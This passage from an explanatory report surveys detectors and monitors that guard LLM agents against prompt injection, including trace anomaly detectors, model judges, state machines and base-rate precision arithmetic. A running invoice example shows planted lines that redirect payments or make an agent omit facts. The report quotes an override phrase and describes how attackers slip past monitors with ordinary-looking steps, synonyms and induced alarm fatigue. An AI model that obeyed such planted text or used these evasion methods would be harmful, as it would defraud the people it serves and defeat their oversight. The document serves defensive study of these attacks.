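Chen and colleagues' classifier reads only text, yet it did well after Jia and colleagues trained it on their own examples, with supportive instructions labelled benign. This suggests that detectors flag every instruction largely because of how developers label the training data, and less because they are text classifiers. AlignSentinel's near-perfect score is somewhat less convincing because its developers ran the comparison and the same model generated the training and test data. However, AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of a benchmark by other researchers.

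### Detectors that read traces

The simplest way to find an odd run is to convert each step into a vector, average the vectors and look for outliers. Advani (2026) tried this in *Trajectory Guard* and found it worked poorly, because one bad step barely changes the average of a long run.

Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order instead. It converts the user's task into a vector of 128 numbers and the sequence of steps into another vector of the same length. During training, it learns to place each task close to its own run and far from the runs of other tasks. It also learns to rebuild the sequence of steps from the run's vector. Advani combines these two aims in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

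L = L(contrastive) + 0.5 × L(reconstruction)

The contrastive term is large when a run lies too far from its task, so it should detect runs with the wrong plan for that task. The reconstruction term is large when the rebuilt steps differ from the real ones, so it should detect runs whose steps make no sense together.

Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 benign runs from two public collections but used anomalies to set its threshold. He had GPT-5 corrupt copies of the benign validation runs, then chose the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The main test used 1,000 benign runs and 836 corrupted ones, so 46% were anomalies. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of the corrupted runs with a precision of 94%, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

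These corrupted runs were mostly mistakes, not attacks. In one, the agent closes a music app halfway through a search for new songs. Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on a security benchmark, RAS-Eval, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs. But that set contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Skynet, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, turns each run into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show which step came next, which agent delegated work to which, and where data went. To train it, the researchers make altered copies of each benign run. Some alterations are harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one of four regularities that the researchers expect of normal runs, for instance by making a step take its data from an unusual source or by prolonging a series of retries. Skynet learns to place the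 harmless copies near the original and the others farther away. Training requires no real attacks, but what the detector treats as normal depends partly on which regularities the researchers chose.

Normal runs also come in many kinds, so Skynet groups the benign runs into 150 clusters. The score of a new run is the squared distance between its vector, z, and the nearest cluster centre, c:

S = min ‖z − cₖ‖², over the 150 clusters k

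When Zhang and colleagues used a single centre, the detection rate fell by about a third. They scored 4,494 benign training runs and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%. As in Denning's test, the threshold depends only on normal data.

Skynet flagged 5 of 562 new benign runs (0.89%) and 89.4% of 808 new anomalous runs. Anomalies made up 59% of the test runs, and 200 of them were ordinary failures with no attacker involved. All the benign runs came from one collection and the anomalies came from three others, so Skynet may have partly learned to recognise which collection a run came from. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audits eleven works on trace monitoring and finds that six report no test across benchmarks or within the target setting.

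In the largest collection of anomalies, Skynet's detection rate was 82.7%, but Zhang and colleagues found that it dropped for planted instructions (indirect prompt injection), because those runs look most like benign ones. Denning's assumption is weakest here, because an attacker who asks for one more ordinary-looking step leaves little for a detector of unusual traces to find. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding checks that read the content.

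### Model judges

AlignmentCheck is the model judge in LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues released for Meta (*LlamaFirewall*, 2025). The set also includes Prompt Guard 2 and CodeShield, which looks for security flaws in code that an agent writes. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the judge compares the agent's whole trace, including its written reasoning, with the user's stated objective. It relies on a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) rather than training specific to the job. *Cybersecurity for Agents* identifies the model as Llama 4 Maverick.

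The judge's answer contains an observation about what the agent did, a comparison with the objective, and a conclusion of true or false. In an example from Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, a user asks an agent to book an appointment and send a confirmation. The agent does both, then tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The judge concludes that the agent has departed from its task, and the software assigns a score of 1.0 and asks for human review. In the tutorial's benign example, the score is 0.0 and the agent continues. Because these are the only two scores, moving a threshold between them has no effect, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to change the prompt or the model.

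*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but does not say what share of the dataset was attacks. On AgentDojo, according to Vaughan, AlignmentCheck lowered the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. The full LlamaFirewall lowered that rate to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. This drop in completed tasks is small compared with the losses reported for CaMeL, but LlamaFirewall does not provide CaMeL's guarantee, and Vaughan notes that the attacks were not adapted to the defence. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves call AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

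OpenAI offers a similar judge with an adjustable threshold, described in *Prompt Injection Detection*. A model rates its confidence that a tool call or a tool's output does not fit the user's goal, and the example configuration raises an alarm at 0.7. OpenAI tested it on 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them with misaligned actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 98.6% of the misaligned traces. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano detected none at that rate, despite an AUC of 0.943. The published examples are also easy, such as one in which a user asks for a half-hour meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up bank accounts.

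Agents sometimes stray from the user's request even when there is no attacker. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a check of 394 actions against the user's intent, in 100 runs without injections. The check flagged 38 actions. The researchers reviewed these, judged that 25 were real departures from the request, and excluded them, which left 13 false alarms among 369 actions, or 3.5%. An operator looking for attacks would have had to handle all 38 flags.

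A model judge doesn't fit the definition of an anomaly detector, because it checks against the user's request rather than past activity. Suppose the employee often asks the assistant to update suppliers' records, but one Friday asks only for payments. An anomaly detector trained on the earlier runs will probably treat an update that day as normal, while a judge should flag it because nobody requested it.

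In this respect the judge resembles a specification check, but a request such as "prepare the payments" doesn't state most of what it permits, and the judge has to fill in the rest. Nobody can list in advance what the judge will allow, and two models may fill the gaps differently. Results for Skynet or Trajectory Guard are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will perform, and a judge's results can't support the kind of guarantee that comes with a written rule.

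### The altered invoice again

A company that screens its invoices with Prompt Guard 2 first has to extract the text, including the small grey type, and split it into segments. The grey line doesn't refer to earlier instructions, so by Meta's definition it isn't an explicit attempt to override them. Its score is therefore likely to be low, and the assistant would read it. Prompt Guard 2 would probably catch an attacker who opened with "ignore your previous instructions".

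Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* divides the work in the same way. In its example, a travel site tells an agent to send the customer's passport scans elsewhere "to better complete the vacation-planning task". Meta assigns this kind of attack to AlignmentCheck, not Prompt Guard.

The company could instead train a classifier on its own invoices, with planted lines as examples of attacks. The classifier might well learn to flag requests to change a bank account, but honest suppliers make those requests too. A request to hide the change is a better sign of fraud, but the attacker can leave it out. The remaining text may then match an honest notice word for word, in which case no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart, because they differ only in who owns the account.

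A model judge has more information, because it receives the employee's request and a trace in which the assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier, edits the supplier's record and drafts a payment. The employee asked for payments, not changes to records, so the judge has good reason to flag the edit. But it could also accept the edit because preparing a payment requires correct bank details, particularly if it treats the grey line as a genuine notice.

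The attacker might drop the edit and ask the assistant only to pay the new account. The trace would then contain the usual calls in the usual order, so the judge would have to spot the wrong account number. A written rule catches that error reliably and with very little computation.

The judge is more useful when the attacker only asks the model to leave something out, because a rule about tool calls can't block an omission. Software can write the contract's one-line summaries, but a model has to write the report on customer complaints. A judge that reads both the complaints and the report can detect that the late refunds are missing, unless the planted sentence misleads it too.

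## The case for combining specifications with learned statistics

The invoice contract lets through an inflated amount that stays within the purchase order. A learned detector could help catch it, since a model of past invoices might show that this supplier has never billed even half that much at once. Learned detectors have a weakness too, because somebody has to decide what they measure. A specification can help with that decision because it lists the events that matter in a task.

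Sekar and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2002. It screened network packets rather than what an agent reads, but later systems for agents divide the work similarly.

### Counting transitions in a protocol

Sekar and colleagues started from the published standards for two internet protocols, IP and TCP, and described each protocol as a state machine, a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. They applied the machines to traffic at a gateway, the computer that connects an organisation's network to the internet. A simplified IP machine has three states:

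- INIT: no packet has arrived yet.
- PKT_RCVD: a packet for an internal computer has arrived, and the machine has stored its source and destination addresses.
- DONE: the gateway has passed the packet on, or 60 seconds have gone by and it has not.

A packet addressed to the gateway itself goes straight from INIT to DONE. The software starts a new copy of the machine for each packet and deletes the copy when it reaches DONE. The specification permits timeouts, which ordinary faults can cause, so checking packets against it would not raise an alarm.

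The system learns how often packets normally take each transition. It counts these transitions over periods from a millisecond to a thousand seconds, for all traffic together and for each source and destination. Network traffic comes in bursts, so the system stores the distribution of these counts, not just their average. It raises an alarm when a count is far enough above the highest range seen in training.

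An address sweep shows why this works. An attacker looking for computers on a network sends packets to many addresses without knowing which are in use, so many of the packets go to computers that don't exist. The gateway can't deliver them, and the number of timeouts from that source jumps. Other detectors often relied on a statistic designed to catch sweeps, such as the number of different addresses contacted in a few seconds. Sekar and colleagues built no knowledge of sweeps into their system, but it could detect them from the jump in timeouts. It could also detect a flood of half-finished connections, because these cause timeouts in the TCP machine.

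The state machines let the learner count every transition instead of choosing among countless combinations of packet fields.

On the 1999 Lincoln Labs data, recorded for the DARPA evaluation, the system detected all 43 attacks within its scope, some of which consisted of only three packets. It raised an average of 5.5 false alarms a day, which was at the low end for the evaluation, even compared with signature-based systems. This figure can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because the researchers merged alarms that were close together in time and did not count benign items in the same units. Other researchers have questioned how realistic the data are.

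The paper leaves attacks that need only one packet out of scope, because its system recognises anomalies by repetition. One line planted in one email that an agent reads is much like a single-packet attack. One fraudulent invoice among twelve, for example, would hardly change any count.

The method should work better against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose the company turned its invoice contract into a state machine, with transitions such as "supplier found", "no record" and "held for new bank details", and an attacker sent invoices from thirty invented suppliers. The contract would hold each one, and the jump in "no record" transitions would alert the employee that someone was probing the system. The machine could also store each amount as a share of the purchase order and learn what is usual for each supplier. That might expose a badly inflated invoice, but probably not one that was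 5% too high.

### Agent-Sentry: learning where values come from

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, apply statistics to the route by which a value reaches a tool call. People first sort the agent's tools into those that act and those that retrieve, and mark which retrieval tools return text that outsiders can write. The agent then reports the source of every argument, and the software checks parts of this report against the text the agent has read. Before each action, the system applies up to three checks:

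1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the tools that ran before. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards.
2. For calls in between, an allowlist holds recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier benign runs. Known values from trusted sources pass.
3. A model judge decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's request, the call, and short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied the arguments.

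The first check learns from labelled attacks as well as benign runs, so it is an attack classifier rather than an anomaly detector. Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces this check with combinations of eleven handwritten tests. Software selects the combinations using labelled runs.

They tested both versions on their own benchmark, in which 39% of the runs were successful attacks, and on runs from AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn, which covers shopping, software projects and everyday errands. All the results below come from runs that were new to the system.

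| Test runs | First check | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Own benchmark | Handwritten tests | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training on own benchmark | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training on own benchmark | Handwritten tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training on other runs from them | Classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
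| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training on other runs from them | Handwritten tests | 87.1% | 93.2% |

Sequeira and colleagues' headline result, blocking 94.3% of attacks and allowing 95.1% of benign runs, is less informative because they tested the rules on the same runs they had fitted them to. For comparison, they report that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs.

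Agent-Sentry's layers make it much faster than its judge alone, but not much more accurate. On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With the classifier in front, the judge handles 3.1% of decisions, which cuts the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. An attacker also has fewer chances to mislead the judge, whose performance depended heavily on its prompt. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

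Agent-Sentry has a good chance of stopping the grey line in the altered invoice, because the new account number comes from an email and an instruction accompanies it. But Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge won't reliably stop a genuine-looking fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place. The contract does stop this attack, because it never takes an account number from an invoice. Agent-Sentry also lets through instructions that change only what the agent writes, such as the planted sentence about late refunds in the customer complaints.

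### AgentWatcher: written rules for a model to apply

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned signal to select content and written rules to check it. When an agent proposes an action, a small language model processes the user's request, everything the agent has read, and the action. The system measures the attention from the action's tokens to each part of the content. It finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average attention and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It does this three times, so at most 630 tokens remain.

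A second model, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, then looks for planted instructions in these passages. Under the rules in its prompt, text counts as an injection if it instructs the agent in a way that takes control away from the original task. Harmless instructions that the task requires are exempt, which should cover "please quote the invoice number". The model gives a short reason for its decision and quotes any instruction it flags.

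On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of attacks from 22% to 1% or less. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. Selecting passages for the second model made almost no difference to the attack success rate there, compared with giving it the whole text. Selection helped more with long documents. In a code-completion test, one type of attack succeeded 10% of the time without selection and 3% with it. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against a GPT-4o agent with AgentWatcher, and the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks when there was no attack.

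Each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions. For the accounts assistant, those would be drafting a payment or editing a supplier's record.

The rules guide a model's judgement, so AgentWatcher has no guarantee like CaMeL's. But they let a company change the detector by editing a sentence. A rule that treats any request to replace an account number as an injection would probably catch the grey line, however politely the attacker phrased it. A badly chosen rule could just as easily do harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email could count as benign. That rule would be a mistake for the accounts assistant, because the grey line arrives in the kind of email the employee asked it to read.

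Wang and colleagues also had a model write ten rules from 100 training examples. With these rules, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded about as rarely, but the share of tasks completed fell to 65%.

### Praetor and TraceAegis: rules derived from past runs

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which automatically builds a state machine from past runs. Each state consists of a tool and up to three tools the agent called before it. Praetor permits a transition only if it occurred in the benign training runs, and it discards states with fewer than three recorded exits.

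Each transition also has guards on the arguments. A number must fall within the range seen in training, widened slightly at both ends. A value from a fixed set of categories must match one seen before. For free text, Praetor converts each string into a vector and computes the centre, c, of the vectors seen in training. It accepts a new string with vector e if

D(e, c) ≤ r, where r = max D(eⱼ, c) + 0.05

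Here D is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors, and the maximum is over the training strings eⱼ. The formula allows new text to be slightly more unusual than the most unusual training text.

In Dang's example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to send an email directly after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because no training run goes directly from reading to sending. For an agent with 15 tools, the state machine had 450 states and allowed an average of only 1.8 tools at each point.

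Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agents and attacks. In three scenarios with regular workflows, attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time without a defence and 2.2% with Praetor. In two less regular scenarios, travel planning and research, the rates with Praetor were 8.6% and 12.6%. Dang also tested 100 benign runs that were not used to train Praetor, and two failed because Praetor blocked a necessary call. With 5,000 training runs instead of 500, the share of benign runs that failed fell to 0.2%.

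Praetor's results depend heavily on how many earlier tools the machine tracks. Dang wrote a set of attacks that began with normal steps. All succeeded when the machine tracked one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Tracking more raised the share of failed benign runs, to 3.2% with four tools and 7.1% with five, because each longer sequence occurs less often in training.

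When Dang attached 1,000 data-stealing attacks to normal beginnings, 14 followed permitted sequences, but the guards stopped all 14. Replacing words with synonyms, however, got 18% of another 500 attacks past the guard on text. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments, such as file paths, lowered this to 0.4%. That result depends on people having listed every sensitive argument, so even this learned system relies partly on a handwritten list.

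*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules that are easier to read. It was tested on an agent that sends patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. It works out from past runs which tools normally follow which, and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises similar units as a rule, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that never occurred before, or if a model decides that the rule's conditions don't hold, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

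With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis reached F1 scores of 0.948 on the hospital agent and 0.936 on the purchasing agent. The same model without the derived rules scored 0.865 and 0.648. The rules helped most with purchasing runs whose steps came in a familiar order but had the wrong content, such as sending a service request to the equipment division. TraceAegis detected 130 of these 150 runs, and the model alone detected 13. Half of the test runs were abnormal, and the reported precision implies false-positive rates of about 8% for the hospital agent and 6% for the purchasing agent.

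Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted attacks, one of which made the agent write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with altered sequences.

### A supplier the assistant has never paid

Praetor's state machine resembles a specification because ordinary software enforces it and it stays the same throughout a run. But Dang calls the system anomaly detection, and a legitimate payment with no precedent shows why that name fits.

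Suppose the company's staff have vetted a new supplier and added it to their records. Its first invoice arrives on Friday. The assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier and drafts a payment to the account in the record. The written contract allows this because it requires only that the account number come from the supplier's record.

Praetor would recognise the sequence of tools, so the result depends on the guard on the account number. If the guard requires an exact match, Praetor blocks the payment because the assistant has never paid this account. If the guard treats the number as ordinary text, the payment may well pass because the number looks like other account numbers, but an attacker's number would look like them too. The guard compares new numbers with old ones, so it can't determine whether a new number is legitimate.

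The defence in *Trident* (2026) also uses a state machine with guards, but an administrator writes the template for the payment rule in advance. In the paper's example, a caterer's invoice arrives with a planted line announcing new bank details. The rule permits one payment of up to $5,000, and only to an account from a vendor record on file. It therefore allows a first payment to a newly filed vendor but blocks a payment to the account in the planted line. So a state machine can be either a specification or an anomaly detector, depending on where its rules come from and what they refer to.

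The other systems that learn from past runs may or may not accept the new supplier. Agent-Sentry learns where values come from, so an account number from a trusted record may pass even if it is new. If the classifier is unsure, the judge has to decide, because the allowlist won't contain the number. TraceAegis's result depends largely on how the language model summarises past runs. A rule such as "pay a supplier whose record matches the invoice" would cover the new supplier, but a list of the suppliers paid so far would not.

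Written contracts also block legitimate actions that their authors didn't foresee. If a supplier sends its first credit note, the invoice contract has no rule for it, and the employee has to handle the note. But someone can add a rule that covers every later credit note. Praetor needs approved examples instead. When Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools, the share of benign runs that failed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. After people had approved 350 new sequences, the share fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates that the approvals would take 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds each.

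These approvals make Praetor somewhat more like a specification, because a person has accepted the new behaviour. But 90 seconds may not be enough to judge an unfamiliar sequence, and each approval covers particular examples without recording why they are acceptable. TraceAegis's rules are easier to turn into a specification. For example, a nurse could read the rule about knee and arm pain, correct it and add hip pain before the hospital used it.

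Without such a review, a derived rule also preserves unsafe past practices, such as staff accepting new bank details by email. Dang therefore recommends collecting the training runs in a closed test environment, where no attacker can influence them.

### Which layer makes the decision

LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, combines two learned detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, with CodeShield's written rules. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall stops the agent's output when AlignmentCheck finds that the agent has departed from the user's objective. One of CodeShield's rules flags database queries that include a user's text without cleaning it, because an attacker could use that text to insert commands. The agent must fix the code before the user receives it. A company that used LlamaFirewall to screen its invoices would still need to write its own rule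 about account numbers, since CodeShield's rules concern code.

Other designs give rules and models different roles. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) describes a system that first applies a few hard rules, for example against destructive commands that nobody authorised. A small model handles less certain warning signs, such as a password near an external destination, and can block the action, have it rewritten or refer it to a larger model. An attacker's persuasive text can't override the hard rules, but it may mislead the models in cases those rules don't cover.

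*MENTOR* (2026) reverses the roles. A model labels the free text that tools return, and fixed rules based on a written manual then determine from those labels whether a call is allowed. This makes the final decision predictable, but a sound rule can still give the wrong result if a label is wrong.

Adding a second layer of defense helps less when both layers miss the same attacks. Dang combined Praetor with Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call separately. In the three regular scenarios, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time against Aegis alone, 2.2% against Praetor alone and 0.8% against the two together. If the two had missed attacks independently within each type of attack, the combined rate would have been about 0.2%.

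False alarms also add up when any layer can stop the agent. If one layer wrongly stops 2% of benign runs and another independently stops 5%, together they stop 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. Agent-Sentry avoids some of these false alarms by using its later layers only for unclear calls, but an attack that its first layer allows with high confidence never reaches the judge.

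## How many alarms are false when attacks are rare

Most of the tests described so far contained a far higher share of attacks than an agent is likely to meet in ordinary use. Attacks made up half of the tool responses in the AlignSentinel comparison and 39% of the runs in Agent-Sentry's own benchmark. A detector's false-positive rate in such a test can still apply to ordinary use if the benign items are similar, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, can't, because it also depends on how rare attacks are.

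### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector with detection rate d and false-positive rate f screens N items, and the base rate is b. It raises N × b × d correct alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem. In the notation that Axelsson uses, with I for an intrusion, ¬I for no intrusion and A for an alarm, it reads:

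P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / (P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I))

For quick sums it is easier to work with the ratio of correct to false alarms:

correct alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The number of correct alarms per false alarm is d / f, which depends on the detector, multiplied by b / (1 − b), which depends on the traffic. The invented invoice detector described earlier had a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so d / f is 18. One invoice in ten was an attack, so b / (1 − b) is 1/9, and the detector raised two correct alarms for every false one, a precision of 67%. If only one invoice in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one, and its precision would be 1.8%.

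Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report the same effect for a real detector that screens prompts before they reach a model. With 90 benign prompts for every 10 attacks, its precision was 0.893. With 999 benign prompts for every attack, its precision was 0.070, meaning 93% of its alarms were false. Both figures imply that the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt, so the drop in precision comes from attacks being rarer.

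### Axelsson's million audit records

Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation with a few dozen workstations and about as many users. He assumed that each day it writes a million audit records and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Twenty records in a million then belong to an intrusion, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. He guessed the number of intrusions and based the ten records per intrusion on an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in system logs.

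With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, precision is 66%. It drops to 58% if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. But if the false-positive rate is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. This is why Axelsson calls false alarms the limiting factor.

Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the installation has 100,000 events a day. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would get about one false alarm a day and at most two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would get a hundred false alarms a day.

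Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep investigating alarms like these. He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he drew on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. This evidence is indirect, and he called for more research. Attackers can also exploit this loss of trust. Axelsson cites advice to burglars from 1948 to tackle an alarm during normal operation, when guards are used to false alarms. Similarly, an attacker could send a company harmless emails full of suspicious phrases for a month so that its staff start ignoring their injection detector.

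Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. The two anomaly detectors for which he had figures raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA came close to what he required, as did two detectors that had learned from the system calls of individual programs. The comparison is limited because both anomaly detectors came from a single 1993 study, and the detection rates of the signature systems fell sharply on attacks new to them. His paper therefore supports the claim that anomaly detectors of the 1990s raised too many false alarms, but it can't show that specifications raise fewer, because he did not test specifications.

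### The same sum for an agent

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 items a day, counting each email, web page, file and tool result as one item. Ten contain an instruction planted by an attacker. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches nine of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign items, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

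To reach 50% precision, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. To reach 90%, it could raise only one, a rate of 0.001%. Developers usually report results at much higher false-positive rates. Meta set the threshold of Prompt Guard 2 to flag 1% of benign texts, and OpenAI reported how many attacks its judge detected at the same false-positive rate. A higher threshold would lower the false-positive rate, but the detector would also catch fewer attacks, and those tests don't show how many fewer.

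Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.009% also takes a very large test. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from two benchmarks of simulated agents, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu obtained the results by running the correct tool calls for each task with no model or attacker involved, so every alarm was false. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no alarms.

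Zero false alarms in 1,872 items is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. Here that limit is 0.16%, about 18 times the rate the company needs. To show that the rate is probably below 0.009%, someone would have to run the detector on about 33,000 benign items without a false alarm.

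Other detectors in the comparison did much worse. ProtectAI v2, a text classifier from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo results and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. PIGuard, another classifier, gave its highest possible score to a message containing only the words "Password updated." A company therefore has to run a detector on what its own agents' tools return, because it can't estimate its false alarms from a test on prose.

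### Items, tasks and sessions

False alarms add up over a task, as they did over the Friday run of twelve invoices. If every false alarm blocks the task and the errors are independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per item blocks 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of harmless tasks that read 50 items. The company in the example runs 2,000 such tasks a day and would lose nearly 800 of them. At a rate of 0.009% per item, it would lose about nine.

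Errors are not always independent. Liu also counted the AgentDojo tasks in which a detector flagged at least one harmless result. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results and would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. The formula would give about 71% if errors were independent and every task had the average of 3.5 results. It also gives about 71% for ProtectAI v2, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard's figure may be lower than the formula's partly because tasks differ in length, but its false alarms probably also cluster in some tasks.

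So 39% may be somewhat too high for a real detector. But clustering also means that if a detector flags the wording of a password confirmation, it will flag it every time, and the employee who needs that task can't get it done by trying again.

The meaning of a 1% false alarm rate also depends on whether the detector judges single items or whole tasks. Suppose the ten attacks fall in ten different tasks. Then 0.01% of items are attacks, and 0.5% of tasks contain one. A detector that reads whole traces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would raise about 20 false alarms a day. If it also caught nine of the ten attacks, its precision would be 31%, compared with 0.9% for the detector that wrongly flags 1% of items.

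This improvement comes from the better detector, not from counting alarms by task. If the company keeps the item detector and groups its alarms by task, the base rate rises fiftyfold, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 39%, and precision reaches only about 1.2%. To stop no more than 1% of tasks, an item detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per item. Precision can also be low when measured per session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports a precision of 7.6% for one trace detector when 2% of sessions are attacks.

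Axelsson admits that he avoided this problem by fixing his unit at ten records. Different attacks and detectors need different units. For example, a line planted in an invoice is contained in one item, while an attack that builds up over several emails may be visible only in the whole session.

### How common planted instructions are

The figure of ten attacks in 100,000 items was invented. Some measurements from 2026 give an idea of how realistic it is, though they cover public web pages and software registries rather than inboxes.

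Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The phrases matched 20,350 pages. The researchers reviewed the matches and confirmed that 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million searched, contained instructions addressed to an AI system. This is a lower bound, because the search would miss unusual wording, other languages, and sites that show the instructions only to AI agents. It also covered few pages behind a login.

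The search wrongly matched about 10,700 pages, many of them tutorials and articles about prompt injection. That is a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, a tenth of the rate the company in the example would need. Yet about half of the alarms were false, because pages with real instructions were about as rare as false matches. Google's security staff had a similar problem when they searched Common Crawl. Most of their first matches were harmless text about prompt injection, so they had a model sort the matches and then checked the results by hand.

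Whether all 9,676 pages contain attacks depends on what counts as an attack. Many of the instructions tell AI systems to produce gibberish, presumably to annoy companies that collect web pages in bulk. Others forbid the reuse of personal data or are meant to reveal that a visitor is a bot. Adding results from two other search services brought Khodayari and colleagues' total to 15,387 instructions. Only 157 were meant to make the reader run a command, and 13 were meant to extract data. Instructions of these two kinds appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, they would be about one page in eight million.

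The 9,676 pages with instructions belong to only 285 hosts, so an agent may read for months without encountering one and then find one on every page of a site. In Common Crawl, nearly half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Many agents never read these headers, and the rate would be even lower for an agent that reads only the visible text.

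Attacks are much more common among skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give a coding agent new abilities. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious. That is 0.16%, about 200 times the rate on web pages. They first searched for suspicious patterns. This search flagged 4,287 skills, so its precision was 3.7%. They then ran the flagged skills in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and two reviewers manually inspected the 762 that did anything suspicious. Some of the malicious skills attacked through code rather than text, so 0.16% is only a rough guide to how common planted instructions are.

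The base rate of attacks in an accounts inbox could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. Attackers have more reason to write to an assistant that prepares payments than to a random reader of the web, and one determined attacker can send thirty invoices in a week. The table shows how the precision of a detector that catches 90% of attacks varies with the base rate.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
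|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million (web pages) | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the example) | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 0.16% (agent skills) | 13% | 59% | 94% |
| 10% (a typical test set) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

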